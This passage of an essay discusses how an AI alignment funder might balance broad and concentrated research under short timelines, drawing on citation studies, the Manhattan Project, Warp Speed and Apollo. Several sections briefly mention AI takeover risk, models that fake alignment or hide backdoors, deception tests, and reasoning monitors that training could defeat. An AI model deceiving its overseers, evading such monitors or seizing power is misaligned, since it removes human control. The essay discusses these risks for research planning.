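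Critics have objected that the score also depends on how many references papers contain. If a paper lists 60 references instead of 20, a later paper that cites it is more likely to cite at least one of those as well, which lowers the score even though the idea is no less original. Reference lists and teams have both grown over the decades, so a comparison of small and large teams has to separate the two trends. Gaps in the citation databases add further errors.

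Even a reliable difference wouldn't prove that shrinking a team makes it more original, because people with a strange idea often can't persuade many others to join, while a project with an established method can use thirty people straight away. Still, an alignment funder could reasonably start a new direction with two or three people, since a larger group would have little to do until the idea takes shape. If the idea works, the difficulty is expanding quickly. A year spent hiring and training ten more researchers would use a third of a three-year horizon.

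### Why cautious choices slow a field down

The researchers in these studies chose their own topics, but even with that freedom, researchers may choose topics that are too similar. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues analysed millions of biomedical papers published over about 30 years. They treated knowledge as a network in which each molecule is a point and a paper that reports on two molecules together adds a link between them. A cautious experiment studies a molecule that already has many links or connects two that are close together in the network, while a risky one connects distant molecules.

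Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* explains how researchers used five numbers to describe a strategy for choosing experiments. One number measured how strongly scientists prefer well-connected molecules. The researchers simulated thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and counted how many experiments each needed to find a given share of the links known today.

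*Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (UChicago Medicine, 2015) reports that scientists' strategy was cautious and far from the most efficient. Their strategy became more cautious as fields matured, while the best strategies became riskier. Caution worked well in new fields, where many experiments had a good chance of finding something, but in older fields scientists kept spending effort on the same small part of the network.

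Drug developers similarly keep returning to proteins that others have already tested. *The clinical trials puzzle* presents a model of this behavior in which they test only about 21 new proteins a year. The model closely reproduces how many drugs have targeted each protein.

Alignment is a young field, but that may not justify caution for now. Caution worked in young biomedical fields because they were rich environments, and alignment may be a poor one. A field can also mature quickly when hundreds of people work on the same few methods.

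The simulation measures efficiency in experiments rather than years, so a strategy of long, risky experiments could score well and still miss a deadline. It also counts every link equally, however useful it is. Ball points out that working out how a known drug acts would be valuable without adding a link. The simulated scientists only had to rediscover links that real scientists had already found, so the simulation doesn't test how well a strategy would produce discoveries that nobody has made yet.

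Scientists have good personal reasons for caution. A companion study by three of the same researchers found that scientists were six times as likely to repeat a known link as to make a new one. New links attracted more citations on average, but UChicago Medicine reports that the researchers thought this reward was too small to make up for the risk. One remedy they suggested was to reward groups instead of individuals, so that one person's failure doesn't end a career. A large alignment organisation could do this by judging a team on all its projects together.

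Publishing failed experiments also made discovery faster in the simulation, because nobody repeated them. Publishing failures would help even under a very short timeline, since it takes little effort and saves other people time within weeks. However, alignment researchers would have to describe failures precisely, or they could discourage others from trying an approach that failed only because the model was too small.

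Concentration can make findings less trustworthy as well as less varied. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* examined claims about how drugs affect genes and reported the finding stated in its title. It proposes that independent teams are more likely to arrive at robust results because they use different methods and draw on different earlier research. A funder that concentrates on three alignment directions therefore has a reason to pay for two or three separate teams in each. That would lose some of the benefits of scale, but a developer has little use for a method that works for only one group of collaborators.

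### New ideas take years to catch on

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed about a million papers published in 2001 for 14 years. They measured a paper's novelty by checking whether its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals with little in common. About 11% of papers made at least one new combination. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

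Highly novel papers were riskier than other papers but had a better chance of great success. Their citation counts varied 15% more, and their odds of reaching the top 1% of their field were 40% higher. An ordinary paper has about a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, so a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance. A funder would still need to support about 70 highly novel papers to expect one to reach it.

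In the first three years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They moved ahead in the fourth year, and their lead then grew. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to move ahead. Highly novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals, and their citation advantage came more from other fields than from their own.

A funder with a three-year horizon who used citations to decide which alignment directions to keep would therefore drop novel work at about the time its citations compare worst with those of familiar work. Asking only established alignment researchers might not help much, since the novel papers lacked recognition from within their own fields.

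Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the delay, which have very different consequences under a deadline. One is that scientists may resist an idea that conflicts with what they believe. In that case the result is already usable, and a developer who reads the paper carefully can adopt it years before it becomes popular. The other is that researchers may need years to build on the idea before it is useful. Better judgement can't remove this delay, which is the serial time that ruled out slow directions in the earlier models.

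Citation counts don't distinguish between these explanations. A funder can try to do so for a particular project by asking what work would remain between the first paper and a method that a developer could use. Novelty shouldn't count against a project that would need only a few months of engineering, but a funder who backs one that would need five more discoveries, each building on the last, is counting on a long timeline.

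AI researchers post their papers online as soon as they finish them, and their experiments are often quick, so ideas may catch on faster than they did in 2001. The measure also fits alignment badly, because a paper could introduce a training method very different from earlier ones, cite the same few conferences as other papers, and so count as not novel at all.

### Judging work by a date instead of by citations

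Researchers may cite an alignment method because it is easy to use, or because others compare their results with it, whether or not it would work on more capable models. If a whole field shares a false assumption, its members will cite each other's work heavily until the assumption fails. A funder that follows citations could then be supporting many projects that will fail for the same reason.

Citation studies also give little weight to exactly when a finding appears, which matters much more when there is a deadline. In a 14-year count, a finding from month 40 scores about the same as one from month 30, but if developers train a dangerous system in month 36, the later finding comes too late for them to use. Small grants could easily produce more citations per dollar and still take longer to finish any particular piece of work. Suppose thirty small teams each need six years to complete a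 method, and three large teams each need two. The small teams would eventually produce far more, but only the large teams would finish anything within three years.

Neither the Canadian nor the Japanese study recorded how long anyone took to reach a specified result. Both also compared scientists within a system that kept funding everyone else, so a Canadian biologist with a small grant could use equipment, software and trained students that larger grants had paid for. If every funder switched to small grants, some of that support would disappear, and each small grant would probably produce less.

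An alignment funder could collect more relevant evidence itself. It could choose the proposals it considers good enough, assign them small or large grants at random, and have independent testers judge which ones had produced a usable method by a date fixed in advance. With thirty grants, though, it would detect only a very large difference between the two grant sizes, and it would have spent most of the money by the time it had the results.

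## Historical programmes run against a deadline

Ordinary research grants rarely require results by a particular date, but a few government programmes had to meet a deadline. Their leaders also had to choose between rival technical routes before anyone knew which would work. The best known of these programmes is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Nelson used it as an example when he argued for parallel development. President Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on 28 December 1942, and the first bomb was tested about two and a half years later, on 16 July 1945. The alignment funder has slightly more time than that.

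### Rival routes to the material for a bomb

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it means exploiting a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium is easier to separate, but the project first had to make it in nuclear reactors, and nobody had a working reactor until December 1942.

Experts were poor at predicting which route to bomb material would succeed. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, reports that many scientists at first had the most hope for the centrifuge, which received much of the early funding. In July 1941 an influential British committee recommended gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. The committee dismissed four other routes: the centrifuge, plutonium, electromagnetic separation (which bends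 a beam of uranium atoms with magnets) and thermal diffusion (which relies on a hot wall and a cold one). The centrifuge did fail, but the other three supplied material for the bombs.

In spring 1942 James Conant, one of the scientific leaders of the US atomic bomb programme, warned that discarding a method could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". On 23 May Conant and the heads of the research groups recommended pushing four routes towards full production at once because they couldn't tell which was most promising, though they did not keep all four for long.

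| Route | Main decisions | Part in the bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Production planning from May 1942, stop in November 1942 | None |
| Electromagnetic separation | Full-scale plant from December 1942, expansion in 1943 | Last stage of uranium enrichment |
| Gaseous diffusion | Full-scale plant from December 1942, smaller role from late summer 1943 | Middle stage |
| Thermal diffusion | Rejection in 1940 and 1942, full-scale plant from September 1944 | First stage |
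| Plutonium from reactors | Full-scale plant from December 1942 | Material for the test bomb and the Nagasaki bomb |

The centrifuge lost priority because parts of the prototype kept breaking under vibration. The Nuclear Museum reports that some research on it continued until the Army withdrew support in January 1944. Smaller efforts also ended. A Princeton group worked on a device called the isotron until February 1943, when most of the group moved to other projects, according to *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, a chapter of the official 1945 report.

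The surviving routes went straight from laboratory research to full-scale plants, without the usual pilot plants. This saved time at first but later caused a lot of trouble. The first electromagnetic units leaked and short-circuited, and in December 1943 Leslie Groves, the general in charge, shut them down. The gaseous diffusion plant was to be half a mile long, but nobody could yet make a good enough barrier for it. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, and by the end of the war it had spent about $2.2 billion.

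Neither plant was producing enough enriched uranium in spring 1944. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, then suggested using thermal diffusion for the first stage of enrichment. The physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop the method for the Navy after the bomb programme turned it down. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running, while Abelson's had only 100 columns. By spring 1945 uranium was passing through all three plants in turn. According to the Department of Energy, together they produced enough for the only uranium bomb of the war.

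The record supports the conclusion that nobody could have picked the right combination of separation methods in 1942. It doesn't show that backing only one method would have failed. A project that had put all its uranium money into the electromagnetic plant would have had a bigger plant, and Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who invented the electromagnetic method, argued repeatedly for doing that.

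### A back-up that became the main plan

Los Alamos opened in spring 1943 and worked on three bomb designs. The gun design fires one piece of material into another. The implosion design uses explosives to squeeze a core from every side at once. The third, a hydrogen bomb, had no realistic chance of being ready during the war. Most of the effort went into a plutonium gun, since one that worked would need only minor changes to use uranium. A small group worked on implosion as a back-up, and an even smaller one worked on the hydrogen bomb.

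In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which came from a particle accelerator. In a gun-type bomb, the chain reaction would therefore start before the two pieces of plutonium met, and the bomb would fizzle. More measurements gave the same result, and on 17 July the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun.

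Oppenheimer took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. For the first month he also kept the people and equipment needed to return to the gun design, in case the measurements were wrong. The implosion design was final by about March 1945, and the bomb worked in July, a year after the switch.

This is probably the most useful episode for an alignment funder. The switch to implosion came about three-fifths of the way through the project, and would surely have come too late if nobody had already been working on it. But the small group had been working on it since 1943, and that autumn the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested changes that made it much more promising. A funder could similarly put most of its money into one direction and keep two or three people on each of several others. Those small teams might never finish anything by themselves, but if the main direction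 failed, everyone else could join work that had already begun.

Concentrating on one approach only works if researchers working on other approaches can switch to it. To develop the implosion bomb, the Los Alamos physicists had to work on hydrodynamics, which many of them knew little about. They learned it within months while living and working together under one director. Alignment researchers at separate organisations, with separate funders, would find switching much harder.

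### More than a race

Nelson and other economists had treated parallel development as a race with one winner. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) argues that the Manhattan Project ran that way until mid-1944 and reached a dead end. It had plutonium but no bomb design that could use it, and a gun-type design but not enough uranium for it. The project's leaders recovered by combining methods they had treated as rivals, adding one they had rejected, and moving people from one design to another.

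Gosling's dates make the change look less sudden, since Groves had decided in late summer 1943 that gaseous diffusion would feed the electromagnetic plant. This doesn't undermine Lenfle's main point that the portfolio was valuable partly because its pieces could help each other. The formula for independent bets leaves out that benefit.

The enrichment plants could be combined because each took in uranium and put out slightly more enriched uranium, so nobody had to redesign one process to suit another. Alignment methods may be harder to combine. For example, training a model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning could ruin a monitor that catches misbehaviour by reading that reasoning.

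Lenfle also thinks the project needed powerful leaders who could see all of it, and notes that its resources were almost unlimited. The leaders ran approaches in parallel mainly because the work was urgent. With more time, they would probably have done more basic research before building anything. This is a reason for modestly more breadth when timelines are short. Lenfle cites early work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that parallel attempts beyond the first three or four add little.

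### Six vaccines at once

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, the first by January 2021. Its chief operating officer told the Senate that the plan was to back two candidates on each of four platforms (Perna, 2021, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). BloombergQuint's *Operation Warp Speed Hedges Bets on Different Vaccine Platforms* reported that in August 2020 the programme's leaders still expected two more candidates to enter trials soon. But GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, lists only six candidates on three platforms.

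| Platform | Candidate | Federal funding | Position on 1 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA | Moderna | $2.48 billion | In use since December |
| RNA | Pfizer/BioNTech | $1.95 billion | In use since December |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | $1.46 billion | Newly authorised |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | In late-stage trials |
| Protein | Novavax | $1.67 billion | In late-stage trials |
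| Protein | Sanofi/GSK | $2.1 billion | In early trials |

(The funding figures come from *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022). Pfizer's was an advance order for doses, with no money for development.)

The probabilities that Ahuja and colleagues estimated help to explain the rule of two candidates per platform. If two of the three platforms had the chances estimated for an established platform, and the third had those estimated for RNA, six late-stage candidates split evenly among them would have a 74% chance of producing at least one success. Six similar candidates on one established platform would have a 57% chance. Spreading the six across different established platforms would raise it to 81%, but Warp Speed considered only four platforms promising enough. A second candidate also reduces the risk that one company's mistakes will cause a good platform to fail.

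Warp Speed chose vaccine candidates for speed as well as diversity. Each had to be capable of entering large trials between July and November 2020, and of producing trial results and 100 million doses by mid-2021. Selecting for speed also helped the funder with a three-year deadline in the earlier model. Warp Speed could estimate fairly well how quickly each candidate would progress because vaccine trials follow a standard sequence.

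The programme saved time by overlapping steps that companies normally take in order. Companies prepared sites for the final trials while still applying to begin the first ones. The government also paid for factories, staff and raw materials before anyone knew which vaccines worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) describes this as "at-risk" spending, because some of the money would go to vaccines that nobody could use. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines. Perna put all the operation's contracts, including those for treatments, at over $31 billion by February 2021.

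Both RNA vaccines were about 95% effective, and regulators authorised them in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. Protein vaccines had the longest record of the three platforms, but neither protein candidate was among the three vaccines authorised by August 2021, when GAO stopped updating its tracker. A programme that backed only the proven technology would have been much slower. Merck abandoned a seventh candidate, which had federal money from outside Warp Speed, in January 2021 because it wasn't effective enough.

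Manufacturing went less well. The operation's chief scientist had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury found too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By 31 January 2021 the two companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses. Factories, raw materials and trained staff were scarce, and having three platforms did not protect the programme from these shortages because the six candidates needed many of the same supplies. Alignment projects with quite different ideas could have the same weakness if they all depend on one company for computing power or access to its models.

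### One route to the Moon

Apollo is a counterexample, because NASA chose a single route early and stayed with it. Engineers had proposed three ways to land people on the Moon. A giant rocket called Nova could send a large spacecraft there directly, smaller rockets could carry up its parts for assembly in Earth orbit, or the main craft could stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back.

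According to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the spacecraft, leading engineers at the start of 1962 thought Nova was too much to develop within the decade. The other two routes looked equally feasible. On 11 July, NASA announced that it would use the small lander. The memo approving this choice also ordered urgent studies of a back-up, but not a second full programme. The president's science advisers opposed the decision and looked for ways to overturn it before NASA signed the contract for the lander. After that, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a change would be "virtually impossible". Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969.

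NASA had explored alternatives before it concentrated on one, but mostly on paper. The small lander began with little support, and the engineer John Houbolt campaigned for it in 1961 and 1962, according to a NASA monograph. *The LOR Decision* attributes the lander's selection to the time and money the Nova rocket would need, and to growing doubts about landing a large craft gently. If NASA had chosen a year earlier, it would probably have chosen a different approach.

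Engineers could compare these routes with calculations because they understood the physics of orbits, and building even two complete systems would have been enormously expensive. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) draws a similar contrast between the Manhattan Project and Polaris, the US Navy's submarine-launched missile. Polaris managers concentrated on controlling one design process, while the Manhattan Project explored several solutions. The paper attributes this difference to the structure of the knowledge each project started with.

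An alignment funder could follow NASA's example when a few months of analysis would show which direction is better. Such analysis may be enough to choose between two ways to build the same monitoring tool, but it is much less likely to settle whether to fund a mathematical theory of agents or a new training method, where the disagreement is about how future AI systems will behave.

### A divided effort in Germany

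Germany had a head start on the bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in late 1938, and by spring 1940 much of the city's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute was working on uranium. Yet Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to a bomb when the war ended than when it began. Rival groups divided the research between them, and the government had little success imposing a coherent strategy.

Having several groups at work doesn't guarantee progress, because each may get less investment than its approach needs. The German case is weak evidence about coordination, though. Germany spent far less than the United States, and even a fully united programme might have failed on that budget.

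Britain had led on the theory of the atomic bomb but didn't have the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival, so it reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site. Small alignment funders that each favour a different expensive direction could similarly pool their money to fund one direction fully.

### How much carries over to alignment

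The Manhattan Project and Warp Speed, the two successful parallel programmes, have less in common than people sometimes suggest. Both paid for several routes at full scale and overlapped steps that would normally follow one another. But moving resources quickly between routes mattered mainly in the Manhattan Project, while Warp Speed largely let its candidates run side by side until regulators could judge them. The programmes also used early tests to different degrees. Vaccine companies gathered safety data from small groups before starting large trials, whereas the Manhattan Project skipped its pilot plants.

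All three successful programmes pursued only a few approaches at full scale, from one for Apollo to six for Warp Speed. None is a precedent for running thirty small projects, except perhaps as a brief first stage.

Historians and economists also return to these programmes because they succeeded, which makes their methods look more reliable than they are. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all did research towards a bomb during the war, but only the American programme produced one in time, and it needed some luck. Its first large plutonium reactor shut itself down within days of starting because a by-product was absorbing its neutrons. The project recovered because DuPont's engineers had installed many extra fuel tubes, despite objections from scientists who thought this too cautious. An equally expensive crash programme that failed would be at least as informative, but far fewer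 people would have written about it.

A more obvious difference is the size of the budgets. The alignment funder's $30 million would have paid for about nine days of the Manhattan Project in mid-1944, even without adjusting for inflation. The smallest of the six Warp Speed deals was forty times as large. With so much money, leaders could add routes without underfunding the others, so they largely avoided the choice the funder faces.

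Both programmes also started with better options than alignment has. When the Manhattan Project began, physicists already knew the main facts about fission and several possible paths to a chain reaction. Warp Speed chose among vaccine platforms that companies had spent years developing. Alignment researchers have plenty of proposals but don't agree that any of them would work on a superintelligence. If none would, the field needs people looking for new directions, and the two programmes offer little evidence about how many.

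Alignment research also has no one with the authority that Leslie Groves had over the Manhattan Project. A large AI developer could give one person the power to close projects and move their staff, but only within that company.

Both programmes were also still useful when they delivered late. In March 1942 Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, thought a bomb was possible in 1944. The project's founders had feared a German bomb, but Germany surrendered before the project had a working one. The project still had a use for its bombs because the war with Japan continued, and vaccine doses that arrived months late still protected people. An alignment method that arrives after an AI takeover is useless. Since programmes with this much money and authority ran late, the funder should plan for its own research directions to run late too.

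The most serious difference is that alignment lacks a clear test of success. The Manhattan Project could measure how enriched its uranium was and how often plutonium atoms split, and could test an implosion bomb in the desert before using one in war. The US regulator told vaccine companies that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective, and trials with 30,000 or more volunteers could show whether it was. An alignment team can't run an equivalent test on a superintelligence without risking the disaster it is trying to prevent. Oppenheimer could redirect a whole laboratory in two weeks because the plutonium measurements left little room for argument. Alignment researchers with an equally bad result might debate for many weeks whether it would hold for the next model.

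## Alignment researchers' arguments about short timelines

No experiment can show which alignment methods will work on a superintelligence, so researchers have argued about how broad alignment research should be largely from experience of their own field. Several of the best-known arguments date from 2023, when the field was much smaller and AI systems did almost none of its research. Their claims about researchers are therefore more out of date than their claims about ideas.

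### Kidd's case for more teams

Kidd (2023) argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that alignment needed more teams working in parallel. Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors.

One of Kidd's premises was that, if timelines are short, the existing teams may not have enough serial time to finish. But new teams help with this shortage only if one of them finds a quicker path or takes on work that can be done in parallel.

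Kidd also wanted research directions that wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Kidd thought mentorship was the best way to train researchers, but mentors pass on their assumptions along with their skills, so training more researchers doesn't automatically produce that variety. Kidd answered that students should learn a mentor's view well enough to criticise it, as several MATS participants had done. That is encouraging, although a student who finds a flaw in one direction doesn't necessarily have another to offer.

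Alignment was also an unsettled field, so Kidd thought it needed more plans, especially in case the problem is very hard. The sampling model of Moreno-Bote and colleagues supports this, because in it testing more options works better when good ones are rare. However, plans for a very hard problem probably take longer, so they are the most likely to miss a deadline.

According to Kidd, the number of teams was limited mainly by a shortage of research leads, people who can set a research direction and lead the work. Alignment researchers get little clear feedback on whether their work is useful, so each team needs someone with a detailed idea of what could go wrong and how the work would prevent it. Kidd thought such people were much harder to find or train than engineers. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, had shrunk partly because it couldn't hire or train enough research managers.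 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a long hiring freeze, then hired five people as soon as one new lead joined.

These are only anecdotes, but if Kidd is right, money alone can't broaden alignment research. A funder who wants to support thirty directions but finds only eight capable research leads can properly support only eight. Training more leads doesn't help much if it takes two of the three years available. The shortage may be easing for some kinds of work, since Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems researching well-understood alignment failures did no better when they started from human ideas.

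In 2022 the alignment company Conjecture ran an incubator called Refine, which aimed to turn unconventional thinkers into researchers with radically different directions of their own. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser scored the result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but not radically different ones. One was still developing a direction, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted more training.

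The organiser partly blamed recruitment. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with people already interested in alignment, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme. Five people are a tiny sample, and even a well-run programme might rarely produce a new research direction. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a funder can get more varied research just by paying for it.

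### AE Studio's many attempts

AE Studio, a software consultancy, spent its profits on brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer. It hoped the interfaces would make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. The company says it began working on alignment directly when the interfaces seemed unlikely to develop quickly enough.

AE Studio bases its case for breadth on three premises: the range of plausible directions is vast and mostly unexplored, the field's people and money are concentrated on a handful of them, and even a direction with a small chance of success is worth trying if there are enough others like it. In 2023 the company illustrated the third premise with the example of 100 neglected approaches that each have a 1% chance of being crucial. If the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is crucial, and with 1,000 approaches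 the chance is over 99%.

This formula for independent bets also leaves out the staff and time each bet needs. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the programme has the equivalent of 15 full-time staff. If they could test ten approaches at a time and each batch took six months, they would need five years to test 100. In the funder's three years, they would test 60, with a 45% chance that at least one was crucial, and would have no time to develop one they found in the last batch.

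The approaches were also less varied than their number suggested. Four of the ten ideas on the company's original list concerned policy, business or recruitment. Of the six lines of technical research, five drew on neuroscience or brain-computer interfaces, and three of those five needed interfaces that the company had come to think would arrive too late. The list is sensible for a company with expertise in those subjects, but the field would need several companies with different expertise to produce a variety of approaches.

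One of the programme's main products is self-other overlap, a training method described in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). The researchers give a model pairs of prompts, one about itself and one about somebody else, and train it so that its internal activity is more similar for the two. They hope a model that represents others much as it represents itself will be less likely to deceive them. They trained five versions of each of three language models and tested every version on 250 examples of a scenario that invites deception. Deceptive answers became much rarer in all three models.

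Training all the versions took about 65 minutes in total, so researchers can try some unusual ideas quickly. But passing a short text test is weak evidence about a system that can recognise tests.

The company also lists GRAM, a method for keeping particular kinds of knowledge in separate parts of a model, among its work. A US defence procurement marketplace has listed GRAM as eligible for contracts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes adding small modules alongside the large general-purpose part of each layer. Labels on the training data determine which modules learn from it. A developer can then offer the same model with different sets of abilities, for example by turning off a module that contains dangerous knowledge. This could make it harder for people to misuse the model, but it does less to stop the model itself from misusing the abilities it still has.

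These products show that a small company can turn neglected ideas into working methods within a few years, but they don't show that either method would control a superintelligence, or that the same staff would have achieved less on popular directions.

AE Studio also prefers methods that make models both more aligned and more capable. It expects future models to keep learning after release, and thinks alignment will survive those changes only if it also helps the model perform better. This preference is a good way to choose between research directions if that reasoning is right, but otherwise it could exclude some of the best safety methods, and the error would affect the whole portfolio. Making models more capable could also shorten timelines.

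### Researchers who don't stack

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that strong alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of them wouldn't let it finish in roughly a quarter of the time. He observed that whenever someone arrives with the vision to lead promising work, they set off in a new direction and do little to speed up anyone else's work. He thought that helpers and good administration might double a leader's speed. He had also tried and failed to get several research leads to work on the same direction.

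Soares saw this as a healthy way for a field to grow but a worrying one when there is little time. In a deliberately crude model, he supposed that every leader's direction would succeed, but only after 30 years of work. Adding people to a direction then doesn't bring the solution closer. Neither does adding directions, because each new one also takes 30 years and starts later than the first. Even if helpers doubled a leader's speed, the work would take 15 years, so a funder with three years would fail no matter how many directions it supported.

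The model is therefore a reason not to hire more people for one direction or to expect new directions to save time. Soares added that real paths differ in length, so new people should shorten the expected wait at least a little.

Commenters replied that this variation could matter a lot. Suppose each direction takes 30 years on average, but has the same chance of succeeding in any month, however long people have worked on it. The average wait for the first success is then 30 years divided by the number of directions. This is the same wait as if all the researchers worked on one direction and progress sped up in proportion to their number. Another commenter pointed out that a direction may need some minimum time. The table below compares the average wait under each assumption, using five years as the minimum.

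| Directions | Each takes exactly 30 years | Length varies, no minimum | Length varies, minimum of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 7.5 years |
| 30 | 30 years | 1 year | 5.8 years |

The results in the middle column are surely too optimistic, because they include the possibility that a team solves alignment in its first week. If a team needs at least five years, pursuing more research directions helps a lot when the horizon is ten years, but not at all when it is three.

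Several commenters also rejected the assumption that every direction would succeed. They thought most would fail, and that nobody could tell which ones without checking. Suppose only one direction in ten can work, and the time those directions need varies as before, with no minimum. Thirty directions then have a 25% chance of producing a solution within three years, while three directions have a 3% chance. If concentrating on three directions doubled the speed of progress on them, as Soares thought possible, their chance would rise to only 5%. This is a good argument for breadth, as long as thirty capable leads exist and each has enough money to work at full speed.

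Other replies accepted that alignment researchers don't stack but doubted that this was inevitable. One commenter noted that academic journals push researchers to build on earlier work, whereas the online forums where much alignment research appeared rewarded people for inventing their own approach. Another thought that good researchers shouldn't expect to be good managers too, so a few failed attempts to coordinate researchers are weak evidence that it can't be done. If those commenters are right, better management or different rewards could make concentration more effective.

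Large, concentrated research efforts can also fail. One commenter recalled famous successes in which brilliant people had worked together on one problem, and another responded with a list of big programmes that failed, including the X-33 spaceplane and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

Someone who accepts the 30-year model and expects superintelligence in three years has little reason to do alignment research unless AI systems can finish what people start, as Vladimir Nesov has argued they can. One response is to work on slowing AI down, which a commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought receives too little attention compared with alignment research. Another is to plan for the possibility that the model is wrong. If success is impossible when alignment takes 30 years, an alignment researcher can only make a difference if it takes less time, and should choose directions that would help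 in that case.

### What a developer would use

In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed judging research done now by whether it would improve the plan of a hypothetical company close to building AI powerful enough to transform the world. If the company holds back, another developer's system may cause a catastrophe, but if it uses its own system as freely as possible, that system may seize power.

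The basic plan would be fairly simple. The company would train its model much as developers do today and use other AI systems to help people judge the model's answers. It would also test whether the model took fake opportunities to seize power, and would keep it away from the most dangerous decisions. Shlegeris then sorted research by why it might help.

| Kind of research | Why it might help | Example from the talk |
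|---|---|---|
| Ready to go | It works now, and the company would use it | AI systems that point out flaws in another system's answers |
| Worst-case | It would work whatever future models are like | Theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center |
| "Gain of function" | It produces dangerous behaviour in today's models, so that people can study it | Tests of whether models can do what a takeover would require |
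| Low-hanging fruit | It is cheap and seems relevant | A student's search for signs of what a model believes |
| Big if true | It may fail, but success would be extremely valuable | Reading a model's internal workings |

Shlegeris wanted some research in each direction, but he expected the mix to change as powerful AI approached. He thought worst-case work and long shots would probably not finish in time. Simple methods would become more attractive once researchers had examples of real misbehaviour, because they could then try many fixes and keep the ones that worked. A field that followed this advice would concentrate on methods for current models but still try many of them.

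Some of those examples now exist. AE Studio, for instance, points to models that pretend to be aligned or hide backdoors. Such models make it easier to test fixes for those failures.

The main risk in this approach is that everyone prepares for the same plan. Shlegeris acknowledged that the plan assumed companies would take alignment seriously, which he considered one of its more doubtful assumptions. If they don't, that alone could leave many different methods unused. He also regretted sounding too relaxed in the talk. He later put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% if companies followed a plan like this and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and called that unacceptable. Such a high risk is a reason for some people to keep working on better plans, even if most are improving this one.

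Shlegeris also had little evidence that this way of choosing had improved his own work. He guessed that it had made his research in the previous year perhaps twice as good, but said it might turn out to have been a waste of time.

### Getting something finished

People who favour concentration also worry that a scattered field won't have anything ready in time. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, complained that hardly anyone was tackling the core difficulties of aligning superhuman systems. It described many researchers as doing theory with little connection to real models, and most of the rest as doing work that was only loosely relevant or developing methods that would predictably fail on superhuman systems.

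One commenter replying to Soares went further, arguing that because powerful AI is so close, researchers should stop trying to solve alignment independently and instead improve existing approaches, while people with influence persuade AI companies to use them. The argument assumes that a well-developed approach would reduce the risk even if it didn't solve the whole problem, and that companies need methods that are mature enough to use.

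The second premise is easy to accept, because a company with only months to spare can't do much with thirty promising papers. In terms of the earlier models, the 3-unit threshold is the point at which research becomes useful to a developer. The first premise is more doubtful, because a method that looks mature on current models may fail completely on a superintelligence. If the first premise is true, several mature methods should still be safer than one, as long as they have different weaknesses. The argument supports finishing a handful of methods more clearly than choosing just one.

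Concentrating research also works only if people agree on what to concentrate on. The essay's author and Shlegeris could both want a narrower field and still recommend opposite changes. The essay's author would presumably have moved researchers towards the core difficulties of superhuman systems, whereas Shlegeris expected some of the most ambitious work to run out of time.

### Which dates to plan for

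The arguments so far are mostly about what to do given a particular timeline. But a funder who thinks powerful AI could arrive in one year or in twenty also has to decide how much to prepare for each.

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) separates how likely each timeline is from leverage, meaning how much good a given strategy would do if that timeline turned out to be right. A funder should multiply the two, so an unlikely timeline can still deserve a lot of money if the money would do an unusual amount of good in that case.

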